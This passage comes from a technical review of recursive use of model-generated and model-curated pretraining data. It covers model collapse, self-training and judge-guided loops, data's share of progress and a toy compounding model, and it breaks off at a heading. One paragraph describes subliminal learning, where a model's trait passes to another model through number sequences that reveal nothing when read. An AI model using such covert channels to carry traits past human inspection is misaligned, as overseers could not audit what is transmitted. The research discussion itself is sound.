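The paper reports a multiplier of 1.48, so the 200 million tokens were worth about 296 million. This gain is useful but far smaller than those reported in experiments that compared rewritten text with lightly filtered text or measured only training speed.

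The team did better by combining the versions into long documents called megadocs. One method placed all the rewrites of a page in a row, followed by the original, and raised data efficiency to 1.64. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. This may be for the same reason that the harder ordering helped in chess, since the model has to reconstruct a detailed page from less detailed versions.

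In the other method, Kim and colleagues divided each page into pieces and had Llama explain in writing, at every join, how the next piece followed from what came before, rather than restate the page. This gave the paper's highest figure, 1.80, and raised average accuracy on three easy benchmarks by 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for separate rewrites. But they explicitly asked Llama for missing background knowledge, so they worry more about distillation here than with ordinary rewriting.

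Long documents seem to help largely by postponing overfitting, the point at which a model starts memorising its training text instead of learning from it. With the best settings at 32 versions per page, the model could train on long documents for five times as many steps as on separate rewrites. With the settings that suited separate rewrites, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions, which is consistent with how one would expect augmentation to work.

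### The outside rewriter

Llama 3.1 8B, which did the rewriting, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the model trained on its rewrites. Kim and colleagues had little choice but to use a stronger model, because one trained on 200 million tokens can't follow an instruction to rewrite a page. Their figures therefore combine any benefit of restating the text with whatever Llama added from its own knowledge.

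They give three reasons to expect gains without a stronger rewriter. One is that the larger student gained more. When they increased the student from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the reduction in loss grew by at least 0.06 for all three methods, whereas gains from distillation should shrink as the student approaches its teacher. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both students had seen the same 200 million tokens of human text and so knew far less than Llama. The larger one may have learned more of what Llama added.

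In some experiments, including the QuALITY result and Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, models improved without a stronger teacher. These experiments are more persuasive than indirect evidence because they test the question directly, but neither of the two named here measures the data efficiency of ordinary rewriting in pretraining.

Their remaining argument is the comparison with image augmentation. Several studies, including those that varied the rewriter's size, found that rewriters stop improving beyond a certain size. If restating a page is a simple skill, a developer's own model may already do it about as well as any other, and lacking a stronger teacher would make little difference.

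Another experiment tested self-distillation, in which a new model trains on text freely generated by another model of the same design that has seen the same data. This improved single models, but averaging the predictions of many such models gave an estimated limit of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for models trained on human text alone. With rewriting, the limit was at least 0.12 lower. Rewriting therefore provides a benefit that averaging can't, but of these methods, only self-distillation used no outside model.

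### Augmentation or a growing ability?

The evidence suggests that plain rewriting works as data augmentation, with a limited benefit. More rewrites of each web page eventually stopped lowering the loss, and a much larger rewriter barely improved the QuALITY results. Hundreds of rewrites did keep producing gains on QuALITY, but that doesn't contradict this view, because the gains were on questions about a few specific articles. If a data efficiency of 1.48 held for the whole DCLM corpus, which is a very large extrapolation, its 3.8 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 5.6 trillion, still little more than a third of what the largest Llama 3 model trained on.

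The image comparison that makes Kim and colleagues optimistic is also a reason to doubt that gains will compound from one model to the next. If rewriting needs no stronger teacher because it is a simple skill, a stronger model would not be much better at it. A frontier developer could still benefit from rewriting, but most of the benefit would come the first time.

Generating new documents is more likely to benefit from a better model. In Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, the share of documents with factual errors fell from 15.1 to 8.7 percent when the 3-billion-parameter model had more text to learn from, and to 6.5 percent with the 6-billion-parameter model. The share unrelated to their source fell from 25.6 to 7.8 and then 6.0 percent. The largest model also gained the most relative to the gain from extra human text. But its successor was larger too, so these results don't show how much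 of the difference came from better generated text.

Explaining the reasoning behind a page should depend even more on the model's capability, since a model has to understand an argument before it can fill in the missing steps, and it may fill them in wrongly. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a related problem in post-training, the stage after pretraining. In that paper, a model improved by working on problems it had written itself. The method checks whether the model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct, so an error that the model makes consistently still enters its training data. The paper concludes that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

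## What happens when the loop runs for several generations?

If a model's consistent errors enter its successor's training data, the successor may repeat them and pass them on. Improvements could pass down in the same way. The direct test would pretrain several models in a row, each from scratch on data that the previous one had filtered or rewritten, and compare them at equal compute. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers have run smaller loops, mostly by training an existing model further on its own text.

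### How rare text disappears

Suppose a model learns exactly how often each word occurs in a corpus, then writes a new corpus of the same length by drawing words at random at those rates. A word that occurred once in the original will occur once in the copy on average, but it has a 37 percent chance of not occurring at all. The next model learns only from the copy, so it gives the missing word a probability of zero, and the word can never come back. Words that were rarer in the original are more likely to be lost.

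| Occurrences in the original | Chance of loss after 1 copy | Chance of loss after 12 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 23% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Under 0.0001% |

In this example, sampling alone removes the rare words, even though no model makes a mistake. Each generation also lacks every word that earlier generations lost.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. In the early stage, models lose rare cases, and in the late stage their output narrows until it barely resembles the original data. In the word-copying example, a single word eventually fills the whole corpus. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and their training doesn't find the best possible fit.

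To test this on a language model, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage of 64 tokens with 64 more, then fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Perplexity on real articles started at 34 and worsened by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly. They generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably reduced its variety faster than random sampling would have.

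In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran an experiment much like the word-copying example. The model predicted each word from the previous two and was first trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations of training only on its predecessors' text, it had lost about four-fifths of the rarer words. A calculation based only on random sampling predicted the surviving share to within 0.03 in every generation, so sampling loss explains almost all of the collapse in a model this simple.

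After ten generations, OPT-125m retained 59 percent of the rarer words, while the same calculation predicted 33 percent. Le restarted every generation from the same pretrained model, which had learned many of those words elsewhere and could reintroduce them. A successor pretrained from scratch would lack that earlier training, so fine-tuning experiments may understate the danger. On the other hand, a corpus of trillions of tokens contains most words thousands of times, so sampling would be more likely to remove obscure facts than vocabulary.

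### Adding human text

The simplest protection is to keep human text in every generation's training data. Le tried several amounts of human text with the simple word model. The results below are for Darwin's book after 12 generations.

| Training text in each generation | Rarer words kept | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Only generated text | 20% | 7.7-fold |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 2.8-fold |
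| 30% new human text | 75% | 1.6-fold |
| 50% new human text | 86% | 1.3-fold |
| All earlier corpora, including the original | 100% | 1.3-fold |

The last row confirms Gerstgrasser and colleagues' 2024 finding that models avoid collapse if developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. Because the original corpus stays in the mix, no word can disappear from the training data. Perplexity still rose by about 30 percent, so keeping the original data limited the damage but did not make later models better than the first.

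Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out when later models can be better. They studied a model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting. Each new corpus takes a share α of its text from new human writing and the rest from the latest model. If n is the size of the corpus and R the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities, then in generation t

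R_t = (n₀ / n_t) × R₀ + ((n_t − 1) / n_t) × (1 − α_t)² × R_(t−1)

Each model's error combines the error from sampling a finite corpus with the error inherited from the previous model, which human text dilutes. With no human text and corpora of constant size, the error grows in each generation by about R₀, the error of the first model. With 10 percent human text, it levels off at 5.3 times R₀, and with 50 percent at 1.3 times. In all of these cases, no later model has a lower error than the first.

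However, the error falls towards zero if the human share stays above some fixed level and the corpora grow without limit. This is the improvement in the paper's title, but it takes a lot of human writing. With a 10 percent share, a developer would need corpora about five times larger each generation, with five times as much new human text, to guarantee that every model beats its predecessor. The human share can also shrink over time, but in the paper's examples the amount of new human text still rises each generation.

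By the same formula, if the corpus stays the same size and a tenth of it is new human text, a model trained only on that tenth would have an error of 10 times R₀. Adding generated text reduces this to 5.3 times R₀, because the previous model has retained some of what it learned from older human text. In this theory, keeping all the human text works much better, because after ten generations the developer would have twice the original sample and half the original error.

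Filtering out generated text can help if the filter can distinguish it from human text. Suppose 10 percent of a corpus is human text, and a detector keeps 90 percent of the human text and 20 percent of the generated text. Filtering then raises the human share to 33 percent but discards almost three-quarters of the corpus. A filter that chose at random would shrink the corpus without changing the human share.

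A model that only counts words can't benefit from seeing the same fact in a form that is easier to learn, so the theory leaves out the main reason to expect gains from rewriting. The theory does describe the risk of letting generated text replace human text.

Le also doubts that the supply of human text would last. People who can ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves and repeat the model's answers in what they write. In a simple economic model in which everyone faces the same costs, the language model's accuracy settles at one minus the cost of finding an answer oneself, measured as a share of the value of a correct answer. If that cost is 30 percent of the value, people rely on the language model until its accuracy falls to 70 percent. Le has not tested this on real people.

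### Training on free continuations

Many of the collapse experiments used tiny models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used larger ones, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. In each of three rounds, the model generated 1 billion tokens and was then pretrained further on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The paper reports scores averaged over six benchmarks.

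| Model | Tokens of real text as a prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7 billion | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13 billion | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The declines are small, but results got worse in every setting in every round, which would be unlikely if the declines were just noise. The larger model did no better than the smaller one. Perplexity on the original pretraining corpus was also higher after three rounds in all six settings. As a check, the team trained the starting models on 1 billion tokens from the corpus the Allen Institute had used for the next stage of training. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3,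 so further training wasn't harmful in itself.

GPT-4o also compared samples of generated and original text. When the smaller model generated text without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the generated text over the original in 11 percent of comparisons after the first round and 1.4 percent after the third.

Filtering the generated text by perplexity did not produce a gain, though the team tried it only on the smaller model and for one round. They generated three times as much text as they needed and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third worked best, but it only brought the average back to its starting value of 59.9.

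Over more generations, a filter that prefers predictable text can remove most of the rarer words. In the OPT-125m experiments by Le, keeping the half of the samples to which the model gave the highest probability left 5 percent of the rarer words after ten generations, compared with 57 percent when a random half was kept. Rare text is less predictable almost by definition, so such a filter removes it first. With the simple word model, a filter that favoured rare words kept more of them, but perplexity rose even faster than with no filter because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

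Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from pipelines that "inject external intelligence". The first conclusion fits their results, which are good evidence against training a model on text it generates freely. They are weak evidence about rewriting, because OLMo-2 was continuing text with at most 64 tokens of a real document to guide it, whereas the Llama model that learned more from its own versions of the QuALITY articles than from the originals was rewriting complete pages. The training data in each round also contained none of the original text.

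### Loops with an outside judge

A judge can keep a model from learning indiscriminately from its own text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finished model to supervise the pretraining of a new one, a method called self-improving pretraining. For each 128-token passage, the new model reads the preceding text and writes several continuations. The judge scores these along with the original passage and sometimes a rewrite by the finished model. Training then makes the best candidate more likely and the worst one less likely. Early in training, the highest-scoring candidate is usually the original or the rewrite. Later, it is increasingly often one of the new model's own continuations.

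The new model started as a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already completed its pretraining. In the main test of quality, it wrote 16 continuations per passage, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged them. The average score on eight standard benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 50.8, while ordinary further training lowered it to 46.8. The judge preferred the new model's text to the starting model's 86 percent of the time, but this result is less persuasive than the benchmarks because that judge had also supervised the training.

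When Tan and colleagues removed the judge and trained the model on a single continuation of its own, it learned to write meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its text beat the starting model's in only 2 percent of comparisons.

They also trained a model from scratch, with safety as the main goal. The average safety score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining, 96.7 with training on rewrites alone, and 97.5 when a judge chose between the rewrite and the model's own attempt. Most of the safety gain came from rewriting. The judge mattered more for the quality of ordinary text. The model trained with the judge won 32 percent of comparisons with the fully pretrained Llama 2, while the one trained on rewrites alone won under 2 percent.

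The method requires a lot of judging, because comparing 16 continuations in pairs takes 120 comparisons for every 128-token passage. Comparing each continuation with a single reference instead took less compute but gave worse results.

Tan and colleagues say the finished model usually comes from a previous turn of the same loop. In their experiments, however, the loop ran only once, with fixed judges and rewriters from outside it. They argue that distillation doesn't explain their results, because their small model beat the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on safety and quality. This comparison can't rule out distillation, because the base version lacks the later training in following instructions that their judges had received.

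A loop called KITE ran for longer, though only in instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first examines how ordinary generated data affects individual skills. Training on this data made a Llama model better at data and money problems, where it was already strong, but worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak, and an average score can hide such losses.

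KITE counteracts it by having the model write new questions about its weakest skills. It infers these skills from the model's right and wrong answers, using a statistical method from educational testing. KITE then selects questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, which avoids questions that are too easy or too hard. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini supplies verified answers. Each generation starts again from the same base model and trains on all the verified data so far, including the original human examples.

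Over five generations, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 48.4, compared with 47.5 from training on the human examples alone. The team ran this model for nine generations, and its scores kept rising on every benchmark, which they describe as "continued but diminishing returns rather than runaway gains or collapse".

The longest run of improvement among these loops is nine generations without a reversal. But the gains are small, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some distillation occurs through the verified answers. The verifier also never improved. If each model verified answers for the next, the loop could level off sooner if the models approved their own mistakes, or later if they became better verifiers.

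### Rewriting a rewrite

Rewriting gives a model a source to follow, but that source can deteriorate if a model keeps rewriting its own output. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, using hospital notes and rewriters with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Even a single rewriting pass lost detail. In a small sample, 97 percent of the claims in Mistral's rewrites agreed with the original notes, but the rewrites preserved only 81 percent of the original claims. For Llama, the figures were 90 and 59 percent. Classifiers that used rewritten notes could still predict whether a patient would die in hospital or return within 30 days, but they were noticeably worse at choosing among about 8,000 diagnostic codes, a task that depends on details.

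The team then had the rewriter rewrite its own output for five rounds. Predictions of readmission stayed about as accurate, while the accuracy of diagnostic coding fell gradually, sometimes by a large margin. The rewriter never trained on the notes, so the decline reflects repeated rewriting without the errors that successive models would add.

A developer can avoid this loss by going back to the original page in every generation, which is another reason to keep an archive. This won't help if the crawled pages are already rewrites of other pages. Rewritten notes improved results even on rare cases when they were used alongside the originals. Adding one set to the training data raised the F1 score from 0.04 to 0.10 on diagnostic codes that occurred only ten times.

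### Filtering the corpus again

Repeated filtering avoids these problems in one respect, since a filter never changes the text. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes a loop for removing harmful material. Developers train a model on the whole corpus and have it score every document against written rules. They drop the documents that fail, train a new model on the rest, and repeat. Young hopes each cleaner model will detect subtler harmful material than its predecessor did.

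Young proves that the loop must eventually stop changing the corpus. But this follows simply because each round can only remove documents from a finite collection, and it would be just as true of a terrible filter. A second result concerns speed. If every round removes a fraction p of the harmful material that remains, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that removes 80 percent of harmful text in the first round and half the remainder in the second leaves 10 percent. Young presents this as an advantage even if the filter never improves. But a filter that judges each page the same way twice would remove nothing in the second round, so later models must judge differently to remove more. They may also judge worse. Young acknowledges that a model that has never seen harmful text may fail to recognise it, though such text might also stand out as unusual.

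Mistakes also accumulate from round to round. If each round wrongly dropped 5 percent of the remaining good pages, ten rounds would drop about 40 percent of them. In the closest experiment on quality filtering, Wang and colleagues retrained a small classifier on its own selections, and only the first round helped, though Young's loop would train a new language model each time.

Young reports no experiments and says that existing studies of filtering stop after one pass. The nearest case is Llama 3. Its developers used Llama 2 to select its data but published no comparison that isolates the effect of the loop. Young suggests that a medium-sized model and five to ten rounds would be enough for a useful test.

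### Outdated facts and hidden traits

Copies can also preserve facts that are no longer true. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had a set share of them change cities between generations of OPT-125m. Each generation trained on 30 percent current text and 70 percent text from its predecessor. When 40 percent of the people moved each time, models that restarted from the original pretrained weights gave an outdated city for 8 percent of the people. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights did so for 21 percent, although they also gave more correct answers. Models trained only on current text gave outdated answers for at most 3 percent. A developer who reuses old rewrites or lets an old model supply facts could carry such errors forward even if the copying were perfect.

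Some traits may pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a model it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes developed the same enthusiasm for cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models from Alibaba and Google. Reading the training data would not reveal the trait, because the data contains only numbers.

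These experiments used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In pretraining, any such signal would have to survive being mixed with trillions of tokens from many other sources. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that explanation is right, ordinary pretraining may not produce the effect at all, because it adjusts every parameter. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models, where the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

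## How much past progress came from better data?

Nobody appears to have run the loop through several generations of pretraining, but developers have published better corpora almost every year since 2019, and researchers can measure how much those corpora improved models. If better data explains much of past progress, and language models did much of the preparation, there is more reason to expect substantial gains from the loop.

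### Old recipes on new data

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast site, Patel and Han (2026) chose one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the model's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and settings such as how fast it learns. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. Patel and Han trained models with old recipes on new corpora, and with new recipes on old corpora, so that they could vary the data and the recipe separately.

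They averaged scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise. They did not compare losses on a fixed text, because any text would have favoured the training corpora most like it.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget Patel and Han used, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 (1.51x a year), and six years of better recipes gave 3.7 (1.24x a year). They describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But multipliers compound, so it makes more sense to count doublings. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so data's share was roughly two-thirds.

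The two gains seemed mostly independent. Adding a fixed number of points for the corpus and a fixed number for the recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But improving both together gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, far less than the 44x from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x. The separate figures therefore can't be combined into a total, and the two-thirds figure is only a rough estimate.

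A compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves of score against compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on the old corpus scores 35 with 10¹⁸ operations and 40 with 10¹⁹. Trained on the new corpus, it scores 33 with 10¹⁷ and 40 with 10¹⁸. The new corpus needs a tenth of the compute to reach 40, so the multiplier is 10. It needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach 35, instead of 10¹⁸, so the multiplier at that score is only about 5. The multiplier depends on the score chosen because the two curves have different slopes.

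A little noise can change the multiplier a lot. In the example, if a lucky run had given the old corpus a score of 41 instead of 40 at 10¹⁹ operations, the multiplier would have been about 7 instead of 10. Patel and Han give error ranges of one standard deviation, which are narrower than the 95 percent ranges common in research, and they acknowledge that using benchmarks made their results noisier than using loss would have.

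### What the 12.0x contains

The starting point, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens after deduplication and filtering. They come from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so even the baseline was selected by people and wasn't raw web text. Between OpenWebText and Ultra-FineWeb, developers began to crawl the whole web, got better at extracting text and removing duplicates, refined their filtering rules, and trained quality classifiers. Most of this work was ordinary software engineering that used language models little. The classifiers relied on them more, since Ultra-FineWeb's classifier was trained partly on a language model's grades and on chatbot answers.

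The year-by-year results can't show how much the crawl, extraction, deduplication and filter each contributed, because there is only one corpus per year and successive corpora can differ in all four. Even a clear jump in the year when model-trained classifiers arrived could be partly due to cleaner extraction. To separate these effects, someone would have to train models on the 2025 crawl with and without its classifier, then repeat the test for each of the other steps.

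Earlier experiments give some idea of how much model-made curation might have contributed. When Wettig and colleagues selected text using GPT-3.5's judgments of educational value, the multiplier was about 1.5. If curation contributed a factor of 1.5 to the 12.0, everything else contributed a factor of 8; if curation contributed a factor of 4, everything else contributed a factor of 3. Patel and Han's results are compatible with either split.

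Language models can't be credited with everything classifiers contributed, because OpenAI had already filtered GPT-3's training data with a classifier trained on human choices. The models' contribution is how much better a filter becomes when they help define good text. The DataComp-LM experiments don't isolate this, because the examples that improved the filter combined chatbot answers with explanations people had written on Reddit.

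The 12.0x also includes very little benefit from having more text. By the compute rule, 10¹⁹ operations can train a model of 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than one pass over OpenWebText. With the same compute, a model of 100 million parameters would make about two passes, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that so little repetition does almost no harm. A wider crawl could help these small models by giving a filter more pages to choose from, but they would gain almost nothing from the reduced repetition. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would be far too few for a model trained on trillions, so the experiment greatly understates the value of larger crawls to leading developers.

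Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a corpus. Their figure is thus no guide to what rewriting has added.

### DatologyAI's larger figures

Much larger multipliers come from DatologyAI, the data-curation company behind BeyondWeb. In the talk *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, the company's chief executive, Morcos (2026), reports a saving of 145x for models that handle both pictures and text.

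In the talk's controlled test, DatologyAI trained on about 25 billion tokens from a public dataset before and after curation, with everything else unchanged, and curation raised the score by about 14 percentage points. The 145x saving comes from a separate comparison between its model trained on curated data and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which scored within about a point of it after far more training. The two developers used different designs, training methods and starting points, so the saving can't be credited to data alone. DatologyAI's training run also covered only the part that connects an image model to a language model, not building both from scratch.

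The controlled test is better evidence for curation, but converting 14 points into a compute multiplier would require knowing how quickly the uncurated model's score rises with compute. The write-up of the talk also doesn't list the benchmarks in the average.

For text, Morcos reports slightly better results than Alibaba's Qwen3 on a multilingual version of MMLU, with about an eighth of the compute. This too compares separately developed models. The tenfold saving mentioned elsewhere in the talk is an illustration rather than a measurement.

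A line through the scores of two models, each trained on a trillion curated tokens, passed close to the score of Trinity Large, an Arcee AI model that was also trained on curated data and used about 50 times as much compute. Performance on curated data therefore stayed predictable over that range. But these figures all come from a company that sells curation, and they can't show whether curation's advantage grew or shrank with scale, because no version of Trinity Large was trained on uncurated data.

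### What small models leave out

Patel and Han warn that their data gains may shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text and would have to repeat a strictly filtered corpus many times. They also think the experiment understates the value of work on model design. In their view, that work helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a test that stops at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure. Training the largest Llama 3 model took almost four million times as many operations.

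They cite *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes several such changes. One stops numbers from growing too large inside the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. It barely affects loss in small models, but large ones need it to train stably. Another is the mixture-of-experts design. Millidge estimates that the largest models without it have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the largest with it about 10 trillion.

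Experiments support the idea that some improvements grow with scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations one by one from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. They argue that most of the remainder comes from algorithms whose advantage increases with compute.

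The biggest such change was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this change came before the period Patel and Han cover. The 22,000-fold comparison also extends the trend to 10²³ operations, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Still, if better recipes help more at scale and filtering helps less, data's share of progress at the frontier could be well under two-thirds.

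### Three views of data's share

Millidge argued in August 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which have nearly the same architecture but perform very differently, and attributed the difference almost entirely to training data. He proposed testing old and new recipes on both old and new datasets, and strongly expected the datasets to matter more. Patel and Han's result broadly supports his view, at small scale and for public data.

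Millidge's idea of better data is broader than theirs, however, and includes synthetic problems and expert-written examples that target the abilities developers want to measure. A model trained on mathematical exercises will do better on a mathematics test than one trained on forum posts, but it will be worse at recalling the forum posts. The higher test score is a real gain if people want help with mathematics, but it partly reflects a choice of subject.

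Anson Ho, in an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts much of this argument. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring almost a million-fold gain. Ho doubts that algorithms explain a gain that large, because the two models' designs aren't so different. He concludes that "the bulk of this comes from better data", though he also thinks scale-dependent algorithms were important.

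Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57x a year is far below Ho's 10x. Ho counts much more, including post-training, private data and distillation. As an example of distillation's savings, Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of the original BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. But that saving depended on someone having trained BERT first. Ho also has doubts about his explanation, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very rapid progress.

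In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes is more sceptical of the totals. He notes that he has no experience of training language models. He thinks better learning algorithms have given a gain of less than 10x since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correction of one major mistake in how developers balanced model size against data. That is about 30 percent a year, close to the 24 percent that Patel and Han later measured for recipes. He believes better data matters, but gives no general figure for its contribution.

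Byrnes does offer a guess for one case, nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the hardware, and 8x from better data. Nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, and GPT-2 trained on the original WebText, so the 8x covers nearly the same change as Patel and Han's 12.0x. The agreement is encouraging but adds little independent evidence, because Byrnes chose plausible factors that multiply to 600.

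An exchange below Byrnes's post shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and algorithms without a controlled experiment. A commenter pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two openly documented 2023 model families on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, with about a tenth of the compute, and cited this as evidence of algorithmic progress. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation fits the scores. Another commenter would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it. Under that definition, much of what a curator model contributes would count as algorithmic progress instead of better data.

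### Loss and benchmarks give different answers

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 22,000-fold estimate used loss, and Gundlach and colleagues could explain all but a factor of about three of it without counting better data. That remaining factor would have to cover data selection, better tokenizers and other small improvements. Patel and Han, who used benchmarks, found a much larger contribution from data. Byrnes argues that better training data improves benchmark scores far more than it improves prediction of a fixed text, and tests of FineWeb-Edu showed a similar pattern. Better data may therefore account for most of the progress in answering questions but not in predicting text.

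Before the experiment, Patel had already called data "the real driver of progress" in *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), because open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. He reasoned that competitors can train on a leading model's answers but can't copy its training settings from them. The short gap is indirect evidence at best, since training methods also spread when researchers change employers and publish papers.

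Progress since the period Patel and Han studied may have a different source. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the loss of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, but does not separate the effect of data from that of algorithms.

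## Would gains from model-prepared data compound?

Better data has helped models a great deal, but people designed most of the improvements so far, so we can't infer from past progress whether a model trained on better data would prepare better data for its successor. That depends on how much one generation's gain improves the next. A simple numerical model can illustrate this, but its numbers are invented and it is not a forecast.

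### How much of each gain returns

Suppose better data gives one generation of models a compute multiplier of 1.5. These models are more capable, so they prepare their successors' data a little better than their own curator did. Let k be the share of the gain that returns in this way, measured in logarithms of compute. The second generation then gains a further factor of 1.5^k, the third gains 1.5^(k²), and after n generations the total is

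1.5^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1))

If k is below 1, the exponent approaches 1/(1 − k), so the total can't exceed 1.5^(1/(1−k)).

| k | 1 generation | 3 generations | 10 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.03 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 14 | 58 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.38 | 58 | None |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.83 | 640 | None |

With a k of 0.1, nearly all of the gain is one-time. With a k of 0.9, the limit is high, but ten generations reach only a quarter of it. At 1, every generation gains another 1.5x, and above 1, each gain is bigger than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction between feedback loops, which most technologies have, and self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth in labour or computing. Here, any k above 0 gives a feedback loop, but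 acceleration requires a k above 1.

A smaller k still matters if developers keep adding compute, because a model that improves for any reason may also curate data better. If compute grows tenfold each generation, effective compute eventually grows by a factor of 10^(1/(1−k)) each generation. That factor is about 13 when k is 0.1 and 100 when k is 0.5.

k depends on how much a better model improves the data and how much better data improves the next model, and it is zero if either effect is zero. Suppose we could grade data in points. If ten times the effective compute makes a curator's data 2 points better, and each point helps the successor as much as 1.4 times the compute would, the successor's gain is equivalent to about twice the compute. On a logarithmic scale, doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so k is about 0.3.

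A better model can also improve the data through two channels. As a curator, it can apply a known method better, for example by choosing pages more wisely or rewriting them more accurately. As a researcher, it can find a new method. If the two gains multiply, their shares add:

k = k_curator + k_researcher

### Why the gains might level off

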